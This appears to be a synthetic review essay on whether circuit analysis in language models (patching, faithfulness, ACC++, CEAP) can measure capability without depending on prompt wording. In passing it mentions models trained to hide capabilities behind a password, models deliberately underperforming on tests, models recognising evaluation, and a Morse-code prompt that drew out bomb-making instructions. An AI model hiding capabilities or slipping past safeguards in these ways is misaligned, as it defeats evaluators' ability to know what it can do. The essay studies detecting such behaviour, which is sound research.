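# Circuit-level analysis as a prompt-independent measure of AI model capability

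## What a capability is, why prompts get in the way, and what a circuit is

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. People normally test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and count the right answers. That count depends partly on how the questions are asked. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, instead look for the set of parts in the network that produces a behaviour, called a circuit. If they could find and measure the circuit for arithmetic or for writing malware, they might learn what a model can do without having to come up with the right prompt. Nobody has settled whether that works.

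### Capability, performance and elicitation

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, put numbers on the problem. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, had one language model reword every question (about twenty ways on average), and had another discard any rewording that changed the correct answer. One question, from a set of grade-school maths problems with the name GSM8K, gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total, 188 mm. The model Phi-4 gets it right. It also gets it right when the question becomes very polite, or when the books belong to an artist's studio. When the rewording turns the problem into a string of smaller questions, Phi-4 replies that it lacks the information. (The paper prints that rewording only in part, without the thicknesses. If the full version left them out too, Phi-4 had a point.)

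Phi-4 scores 93.4% on the original GSM8K wordings. Its score falls to 38.2% if a question counts only when the model answers every wording correctly, and rises to 99.2% if one correct answer is enough.

Neither the low figure nor the high one is the model's "real" ability, because both depend partly on the number of rewordings. Adding rewordings tends to lower the first and raise the second. A model that got each wording right 95% of the time, independently, would get all twenty right only 36% of the time. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, a blind guesser with twenty tries would almost always pick the right answer at least once. Thakur and colleagues also relied on a language model to check the rewordings and did not compare its judgments with human ones.

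Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had people check a sample of their rewordings, and the people agreed with the automatic check on 97 to 98% of pairs. They define a question's accessibility as the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly drawn equivalent wording. They label a question reliable if the model answers every tested wording correctly, absent if it answers none correctly, and brittle if the result is mixed. For the median model, 55% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark, were brittle, compared with 20 to 24% in GSM8K and two other benchmarks. Some of that could be randomness, since a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently twice. But in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, changing the wording flipped the result more often than sampling again did. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's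 results differed in 6.6% of repeated samples and in 17.2% of answers to different wordings.

Stronger models have the problem too, and wording is only one of the tester's choices. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next.

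Performance is how well a model does on particular prompts, scored in a particular way. A capability is something the model can do under some input or setting, whether or not it does so on a given test. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a capability, such as better prompts, worked examples, changes to the network's internal state while it runs, or fine-tuning (further training). Good performance is usually decent evidence of a capability, apart from lucky guesses and leaked test answers. Bad performance can result from a missing capability or from poor elicitation, and the score alone does not show which. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, therefore argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Similarly, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's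 own evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because an outsider with better prompts or more computing power may get more out of it.

A lower bound on capability cannot show that a model is *unable* to do something. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than a hundred AI specialists, that "current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Their example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. They call for efficient ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities that are hard to elicit in the laboratory. Some capabilities may be hidden on purpose, and researchers study that case with models trained to fail unless the prompt contains a password. Barez, Wu and colleagues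 (2026) go further in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of mechanistic interpretability. They write that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence is one of the tasks that most require looking inside the network. They add that looking inside takes substantial resources and is often incomplete.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and one sentence is enough to show how a transformer works: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are fourteen, counting the comma. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list at every position. The running total is the residual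 stream, and leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The two additions come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of the information at the highly weighted positions. At the final "to", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy that name forward. MLP blocks work on each position separately, and researchers often find that they transform information or recall facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

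Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they define what each head and block does. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Changing "Mary" to "Susan" in the input changes the activations from that word onward but not the weights.

### Finding a circuit

A network is usually represented as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph that is causally responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that in practice the definition depends on the method, since a circuit is whatever sparse set of components and connections recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. The best-known example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues,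 2022), is the circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by present standards.

Wang and colleagues began by building prompts from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects in the slots. Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56, and GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The result depends on the scoring method, however. The model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a score of 79.7% for the same model on the task. That paper treats the right name as the expected next token,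 which is probably the harder test, since a model can prefer Mary to John and still rank a third word first.

The researchers then made corrupted prompts to compare with the clean ones by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence determines who gets the drink.

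Activation patching uses the pair to find out which components matter. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations, and does the same for the corrupted prompt. Then comes a further run on the clean prompt, in which the output of one component, say a single attention head, is overwritten with its value from the corrupted run while everything after it proceeds as normal. The effect of the component is

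$$s = M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{patched}),$$

where $M$ is the score, here the logit difference. If Mary's lead over John shrinks a lot, the head was carrying information that the task needs. One can also patch the other way, putting a clean value into the corrupted run to see whether that component is enough to bring the right answer back. Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. With it they started from the logits and traced the computation backwards.

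The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a group called Name Mover Heads then attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, including some with minor supporting jobs and a few that make the right answer less likely.

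Patching every component of a large model separately takes a great many runs. Attribution methods replace them with an estimate,

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot\left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupt}}\right),$$

which multiplies the change in a component's activation $h$ by how sensitive the score is to that activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass through the network yield estimates for all components at once. The price is that the formula treats the network as if it were linear. And even accurate estimates for single components go only so far: *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that they do not guarantee a faithful circuit once one intervenes on many components together.

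The last step is to test the circuit's faithfulness. The researcher switches off, or ablates, everything outside the circuit and measures how closely the rest reproduces the full model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, lists several ways to ablate a component, including setting its output to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components depend on receiving a typical value. They instead used averages over the corrupted sentences, computed separately for each template, which removes the information about which name plays which role but keeps the grammar. When they ablated every attention head outside the circuit this way, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit is 87% faithful. The experiment did not ablate the MLP blocks, so the 26 heads do not perform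 the task by themselves.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this work took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two resulting logit differences were 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. This makes it harder to infer a capability from a circuit, since the network may have a second way of doing the task that does not show up while the first one works.

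### Where the prompts come back in

All of these numbers come from sentences built from templates that people wrote, as is usual in circuit research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard procedure that starts with choosing a task and a dataset on which the model performs it. Barez and colleagues likewise say that the main line of circuit research defines a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. Most circuit discovery therefore depends on someone's choice of clean and corrupted prompts, and the resulting scores are usually averages over those prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that performance varies considerably within a task, so a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual prompts.

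The circuit that Wang and colleagues found works by spotting the repeated name, so they reasoned that repeating the other name as well should disrupt it. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Control sentences that mentioned John again instead of Mary produced only 0.4% errors, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Knowledge of the mechanism thus predicted which rewording would cause errors, which is encouraging. But Wang and colleagues concede that one could have found such sentences without the circuit, and some of the heads behaved on them in ways that their account does not cover. Whether a model uses the same circuit when the wording changes is a separate empirical question.

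### Three meanings of "prompt-independent"

People who hope for a prompt-independent measure of capability can mean quite different things by it:

1. a result that stays the same when the wording changes;
2. a result that someone computes from the weights without running any input;
3. a bound that holds over all inputs.

Meaning (1) is the most modest. Barez and colleagues propose a version of it for circuits, called "paraphrase consistency": measure the effect of intervening on the same components across several rewordings of each prompt, and give a score of 1 if the effect never changes. A circuit found by patching may or may not pass this test. Measures that don't use circuits can also be stable. For example, the average accessibility of a benchmark's questions is just an average of ordinary test results, and it should also change little when one fair sample of wordings replaces another.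 A result that held across ten wordings may still fail on an eleventh, or on a prompt in Morse code.

Meaning (2) is appealing because the weights are the same whatever the prompt, but it rules out patching, which consists of running prompts. Wang and colleagues partly met this standard when they used the weights of a Name Mover Head to calculate what it would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They still had to run names through the first layer to get starting values. The calculation also doesn't show whether anything in the network makes the head attend to the right name, and the copying is useless if nothing does. Finally, calculating an average score from the weights requires choosing which inputs to average over, so the result can still depend on an assumption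 about prompts even when nobody runs one.

Ruling out a dangerous capability would require establishing meaning (3), that no prompt up to a certain length makes the model show that capability. In principle, one could do this by trying every prompt, without looking inside the network. But GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are more than $10^{65}$ strings as long as the sentence about Mary and John. In practice, a bound over all inputs has to come from an argument about the weights. The bound also has to be tight enough to be informative, since an accuracy bound of 0 to 100% holds trivially on every set of prompts.

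## What a prompt-independent measure would have to show

Measuring a capability requires deciding what counts as having one, and researchers disagree about that. Some definitions refer only to a model's outputs, while others refer to its internal processes. The choice of definition largely determines what researchers could learn about a capability from a circuit or from the weights.

### What it means to have a capability

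Much of the literature borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, locates competence in a system's internal representations and inferences, and gives a good example of how a model can perform badly without lacking competence. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters, which is more like a problem of perception than of counting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a base model, which lacks the later training that turns it into an assistant, may be unable to answer a question about someone's mistaken belief in the required format but still give the right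 completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

Good scores can also mislead. The language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by using shortcuts. One was to accept any conclusion made up of words from the premise, so it would wrongly infer "the cat chased the dog" from "the dog chased the cat". *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this case and quotes the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who complain that people who evaluate models often ignore the difference between competence and performance.

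Some researchers define capability without referring to an underlying competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. It treats one failed item as an observation that may come from ambiguous wording or a bug in reading the answer. Under this definition, a model's internals are useful only for predicting test results.

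Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, compare three more careful proposals without choosing between them. On the domain conception, a model $f$ has capability $g$ over a domain $A$ if

$$f|_A \approx g,$$

that is, if its outputs closely match $g$ on the inputs in $A$. Here $g$ might be addition and $A$ the integers. This resembles a benchmark, except that the claim also covers inputs that nobody has tried, so it needs an argument for extending the results from the tested inputs to the others. A measure taken from internals could supply one. If a single mechanism handles everything in $A$, a sample is good evidence about the rest.

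The internal computations conception defines a model's capabilities by what its circuits can do, so a model can add if any of its circuits can, even if that circuit is never active. Anwar and colleagues think this might give stronger assurance about what a model could do after fine-tuning. This definition suits circuit analysis best, but it is generous because it counts abilities that no prompt brings out.

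The latent factors conception comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. Researchers would give many models many tests and look for a few hidden variables that account for most of the variation in the scores. Those variables would be the capabilities, though Anwar and colleagues warn that they may not correspond to anything a person would call a capability. Because the variables come from test scores, they depend on prompts. They also describe differences between models, so if every model in the sample could add equally well, no addition factor would appear. Researchers could check a measure taken from a model's internals against these factors, but the two would measure different things.

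Harding and Sharadin base their own account on an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. Similarly, a model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt format or a way of sampling words, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. The word "reliably" is needed because a program that picked words at random would eventually print the right answer to anything. A model counts as trying, in a sense that requires no mind, when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would also have answered 57 to 24 + 34, so it was not adding. Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural check, in which the output should change when the numbers change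 and stay the same when only the wording does. They accept that outputs may not settle which explanation is best, and that someone may have to look inside the model.

On this account, one has to find both an adder in the network and conditions under which it produces the answer. One also has to tell whether the model is trying, since a refusal or a deliberate mistake does not count against the capability. Harding and Sharadin also identify a model with its architecture and weights, so a fine-tuned copy is presumably a different model. If only fine-tuning could connect an adder to the output, the original model would have the capability on the internal computations conception but, it seems, not on theirs.

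A prompt meant to elicit an ability can also teach it. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a prompt that explains exhaustively, with demonstrations, how to multiply using addition. A model that can add may then multiply, and they know of no accepted way to tell whether the prompt uncovered an ability or taught one. This is a reason to examine the model's internals, since an inspector could in principle check whether a multiplication mechanism existed before the prompt.

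### Six requirements

A measure that could replace tests, or that people could trust where tests run out, would have to meet these requirements:

1. The mechanism is present. The weights contain a computation that does the task, and not just a shortcut like BERT's that gives the same answers on the usual questions.
2. The mechanism does the work when the model performs the task. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss this for features, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for some concept. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, but a feature could do that without affecting anything. Researchers therefore forced it to ten times its normal maximum, and the model declared that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature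 can drive the output. To show that it normally does, one would also want to remove it on ordinary text about the bridge and see the answers get worse.
3. Some input reaches the mechanism. Otherwise the most that anyone can claim is what the model might do with different weights or altered activations.
4. The mechanism's strength is on a scale that matches scores. Barez and colleagues define a circuit's sufficiency as the performance of the circuit alone divided by the performance of the whole model. A circuit that reproduces a bad model perfectly gets a perfect 1, so the number has to become an accuracy before it measures capability.
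5. The method can show that a capability is absent. When a search finds nothing, there must be some reason to think that it would have found the mechanism. Anwar and colleagues list as an open question how to prove absence without testing a model on every input.
6. The method has given the right answers on models whose capabilities the experimenters already knew, including models that lack the capability.

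The scale also has to include computing resources. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, separates the decisions that a system's information and tools make possible from those it can carry out within a budget, and uses a small example to show that one can improve while the other gets worse. The task is to say whether two bits differ. One system sees only the first bit, always gives the same answer and is right half the time. Its successor sees both bits, so it could in principle always be right, but within the allowed budget it can only give the opposite of the correct answer and is therefore always wrong despite its greater capability.

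### An adder that most wordings miss

Suppose a network contains an adder that gives the right sum 96% of the time when a wording reaches it. Only 5% of the wordings that people use for sums do reach it. On the rest, the model more or less guesses, and is right 2% of the time. The average over wordings is

$$0.05 \times 0.96 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 0.048 + 0.019 = 0.067,$$

or 6.7%, while the best wording scores 96%.

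A tester who picks one wording at random and uses it for the whole benchmark will report about 2% 95% of the time. One who rewords every sum at random will report about 6.7%. One who tries ten random wordings and keeps the best has a 60% chance of missing the adder ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and needs 59 wordings to push that chance below 5%. A clever search should do better than random draws, but nobody can say beforehand by how much.

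Harding and Sharadin's behavioural check would also give the wrong result here. When a wording that reaches the adder is reworded at random, the answer changes more than nine times in ten, so anyone who applied the check strictly would conclude that the model had not been adding even with the original wording. Harding and Sharadin offer the check as only one way to apply their definition, and this looks like a case for examining the model's internals instead.

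What a circuit researcher finds depends on the prompts. With ordinary wordings, the adder is inactive on 95% of prompts, so the average effect of patching it is a twentieth of the effect on prompts where it is active. A component that has this smaller effect on every prompt, perhaps one that helps format numbers, would have the same average. If all the prompts come from one randomly chosen template, the researcher will probably miss the adder and may end up with a circuit that is perfectly faithful but only describes how the model guesses.

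The scores that Barez and colleagues propose behave the same way. Their necessity score is the share of performance that ablating a component removes. Without the adder, accuracy is 2% on every wording, so the necessity score is $1 - 0.02/0.96 = 0.98$ on wordings that reach the adder, $1 - 0.02/0.067 = 0.70$ over all wordings, and 0 on wordings that miss it. Paraphrase consistency, their measure of whether an intervention has the same effect across rewordings, is 0.05, exactly the fraction of wordings that reach the adder. The formula reduces to this fraction whenever ablation has one fixed effect on the wordings that use a mechanism and none on the others. So a very strong mechanism could have a low consistency score because few wordings reach it.

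Suppose someone can read the weights well enough to find the adder and feed numbers straight into it. This inspector would report 96% whether half of all wordings reached the adder or none did. Of these reports, this one would be the most useful for judging what the model could do, but the most misleading about how often it does so. To learn which wordings reach the adder, the inspector would have to trace the path from the adder back to the text.

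Even that would not produce an average. If a share $r$ of wordings reaches the adder, the average accuracy is

$$0.02 + 0.94\,r,$$

and $r$ depends on which wordings people use and how often, which is a fact about people that the weights do not contain. For users who hit on the right phrasing 60% of the time, the same network scores 58.4%. The adder's 96% is an average as well, taken over sums. Perhaps it fails only on sums that carry a digit across four or more columns, and these make up 4% of the test. On a test where they make up half, the adder scores 50%. Only a claim that some input brings the behaviour out, or that none does, needs no input distribution.

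Liu proves a limit on what tests can show once the input distribution is fixed. If a system chooses between two answers and a tester tries to reconstruct its behaviour from $m$ tests, the worst-case average error is half the probability that falls outside the $m$ most common inputs. When the inputs are so varied that no single one has any noticeable probability, the error stays near one half, about the same as guessing at random on every untested input. But in the worst case, the system's answer on one input reveals nothing about its answer on any other. A mechanism that serves many inputs would connect those answers, so the theorem does not rule out using the system's internals to predict its untested answers.

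### Lower bounds, rival circuits and hard searches

Tests give only a lower bound on capability, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this that does not depend on how hard the examiner tries. The proof treats both the examiner and the model as systems that sort inputs into classes and cannot tell apart the inputs within a class. Suppose an examiner can tell Swedish from Danish but not Danish from Norwegian. A model that can tell all three apart can answer as if Danish and Norwegian were the same, and the examiner cannot detect this from its answers. A model that confuses Swedish with Danish has to treat them alike, so an examiner who tries both will notice. Passing therefore shows that the model draws at least the distinctions the examiner draws, but it cannot show that the model draws no others. The theorem covers tests that the examiner can grade, and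 it concerns only one ingredient of capability, since a model can tell two languages apart and still translate badly.

Mahran's result holds even if the examiner tries every input. This is compatible with the idea that trying every prompt would, in principle, rule a capability out, because the two claims use different notions of capability. A model can have a distinction internally that no prompt will bring out. Testing every prompt might therefore satisfy someone who fears misuse through prompts, provided that the examiner would recognise the dangerous ability in any reply that showed it, but it would not satisfy someone who fears that the weights will be stolen and the model fine-tuned. The theorem gives people a reason to look inside a network, although it does not show that they will find what they need there.

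One obstacle is that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the network has two copies of the adder and either is enough. A circuit containing just one copy is faithful, so each copy has a sufficiency score of 1. Ablating just one copy changes nothing, so each has a necessity score of 0. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where other heads took over after Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads. Beckmann and Queloz regard the use of several different mechanisms in parallel as typical of language models. Another obstacle is that, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in equivalent examples of the same behaviour can produce a substantially different circuit.

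How much it matters that several circuits can explain the same behavior depends on the claim. One good circuit is enough to show that a network can add, even if another would have done as well. But a claim that the network can no longer add is wrong if the researcher removed only one of several circuits that can do it. Measures based on a circuit's size or shape are also unreliable, because two equally faithful circuits may differ in size. A usable measure would have to give the same result for every faithful circuit.

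Searching for circuits also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding minimal circuits is computationally hard, which does not follow from the number of sets alone. Their result means that no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that most circuit discovery algorithms are heuristics or approximations without rigorous guarantees of faithfulness.

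This problem is less serious for measuring capability. Hardness results of this kind describe the worst case, and a network produced by ordinary training may be easier to analyze. A measure also does not need the *minimal* circuit. An oversized circuit that contains the adder and forty idle heads still shows that the network can add. Showing that a network cannot add is harder, because that requires ruling out all $10^{43}$ sets of components, and sampling a few thousand proves little. Theorists have also shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some planted functions cannot be found efficiently, even with full access to the weights.

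### How much reverse engineering can deliver

The most direct answer to these difficulties would be to understand the whole network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. An inspector with such a specification could look for an adder the way a programmer looks for a function, and see what calls it. Barez and colleagues summarise a 2025 defence of this ambitious programme by Gao, who wants explanations of features good enough to predict when they activate, and circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour without loss of performance. Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of the coverage and robustness this would require.

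Even complete pseudocode would leave some questions open. Programmers have the full source code of ordinary software and still ship bugs, because understanding each line is easier than knowing what the whole program will do on every input.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, reports that the company's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, cites work at Anthropic on models that recognise when they are being tested, where adding a vector to the activations was more effective than more complex methods. The podcast host Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes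 the more modest hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps.

In a companion post, a Google DeepMind team is blunter about the limits of interpretability. The team thinks it produces good qualitative insights but is "weak at being complete or precise", so they choose goals that do not need high-confidence explanations. When they investigate a model's bad behaviour, they look for evidence about the particular incident and do not try to "prove a global negative". They were writing about whether models are aligned, but proving that a model lacks a capability would also mean proving a global negative. The post does list one capability problem where the team expects a model's internals to help, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests.

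The main objection to the pivot, as one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* put it, is that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had invented their theories. That is a fair reason for some people to keep going, but it is not evidence that complete reverse engineering of a large model will work. Barez and colleagues describe a possible middle way, in which developers change the architecture or training to make the network easier to read from the start. They think it unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding, and it would not help with models already trained in the usual way.

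Partial understanding can still count for something on the question of absence. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks some capability, and has a method that finds the mechanism 90% of the time if it exists and never reports one that doesn't. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the capability is there falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 0.09.$$

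A second method with the same 90% success rate and independent errors would reduce the chance that both fail to about 1%. Google DeepMind's team similarly values interpretability because it fails in different ways from other safety methods. But the 90% is invented. A real figure would have to come from trials on models whose capabilities the experimenters already knew, and it could be much lower for a deliberately hidden mechanism.

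## Whether the same task uses the same circuit when the prompt changes

Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates when they looked for the circuit behind sentences like the one about Mary and John. Averaging makes sense if the model handles every template in the same way. Otherwise, the average blends different mechanisms, and a circuit found with one set of wordings may not be a good guide to how the model handles another. Researchers can test this by keeping the task fixed, changing the prompt, and checking whether the circuit changes.

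### One circuit per prompt

Patching is awkward for this purpose because every prompt needs a matching corrupted prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. It starts at the answer and works backwards, finding at each step why an attention head attended where it did.

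A head computes a score for each pair of positions:

$$\text{score}(d,s) = x_d^\top\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot x_s).$$

Here $x_d$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information, $x_s$ is the residual stream at the position that supplies it, and $\Omega$ is a matrix made from the head's weights. The sum on the right comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions. A term adds to the score when the receiving position has a component along $u_k$ and the supplying position has a matching component along $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. The head then converts its scores into attention weights that add up to one.

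ACC++ uses this as follows:

1. Start with the heads that directly raise the logit of the right answer. Take one of them and a pair of positions that it connects.
2. Split the residual stream at the receiving position into the contributions of all earlier components, and split each contribution again by direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight, and remove candidates, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that made the head attend there.
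4. Do the same on the supplying side. Then move to the heads that sent the signals and repeat until none remain.

For GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, the method finds a circuit of about 85 components and 154 connections per prompt. It explains why attention heads attend where they do, which is only part of how the model gets its answer. It does not trace what led an MLP block to send its signal.

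Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced the prompts that the model answered correctly and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of items two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar circuits.

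In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the prompt names the person who receives the gift first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second. Within each group, the 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits instead formed many small clusters by wording, with little sign of grouping by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, which is larger, neither name order nor wording separated the circuits cleanly.

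The GPT-2 result can be explained by the signals between attention heads. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal. A language model, shown text that strongly activates this signal, described it as marking the second item in a parallel pair. The signal also responds to "y" after "x" in computer code. Another head writes the matching signal at the final "to", and a Name Mover Head then attends from "to" to "Kelly". This mechanism cannot work when the recipient comes first. In that case the same Name Mover Head receives different signals, which seem to reflect more general cues about repeated structure. The descriptions are suggestive at best, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in Gemma, had a description that fitted their top examples significantly better than random text.

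Someone who only listed components would see the same Name Mover Head in both cases and might report one circuit. The groups became more distinct when Franco and colleagues compared connections instead of components, and more distinct again when they also compared the connections' directions.

A small change of wording sometimes alters a circuit for a reason that is easy to see afterwards. Pythia-160M used very similar circuits for sentences about people "working at the store" and people "commuting to the station", but the circuit for the second sentence used one head in an additional role, apparently to tell the final "to" from the extra one in "commuting to".

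The multilingual experiment tested mGPT on 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model relied on mostly the same heads and MLP blocks in all four languages, but the signals between these components differed. Circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, and Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the other languages. Circuits differed more between languages that linguists measure as further apart in syntax (a correlation of 0.83) and ancestry (0.88). This comparison covers only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

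In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a different method and found a similar dependence on templates. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which the model must prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". They took 1,000 prompts written in several templates and found a circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, including Wang and colleagues'.

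Discovery methods can return different circuits for different sets of prompts drawn from the same template, so wording doesn't explain all the variation in circuits. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with their attribution method, CEAP. The popular method EAP-IG gradually moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and averages the score's sensitivity to an activation along the way, which treats the activation as changing at a steady pace. CEAP instead weights each step by how much the activation changed. When the prompts were redrawn, its circuits were at least as stable as those of EAP-IG, but circuits still differed between templates.

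Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can try every template. They also tested whether training a model to have mostly zero weights, which shrinks its circuits, would make the templates share a circuit. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the model may have been reusing its few remaining parts for everything.

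### Different connections, same job

Two circuits with low overlap contain different parts but may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task that doesn't depend on meaning. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the models' training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. The rule for getting the answer was the same in every condition.

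They ran this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and drew three fresh datasets for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. Their discovery method, ACDC, goes through the network's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output.

Most of the difference between circuits for different word-frequency bands also appears when the search is rerun on the same band with different random words. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands have an average Jaccard index of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for two circuits from the same band found on different random words. The circuits also differ in size, with those for rarer words being bigger in the four larger models.

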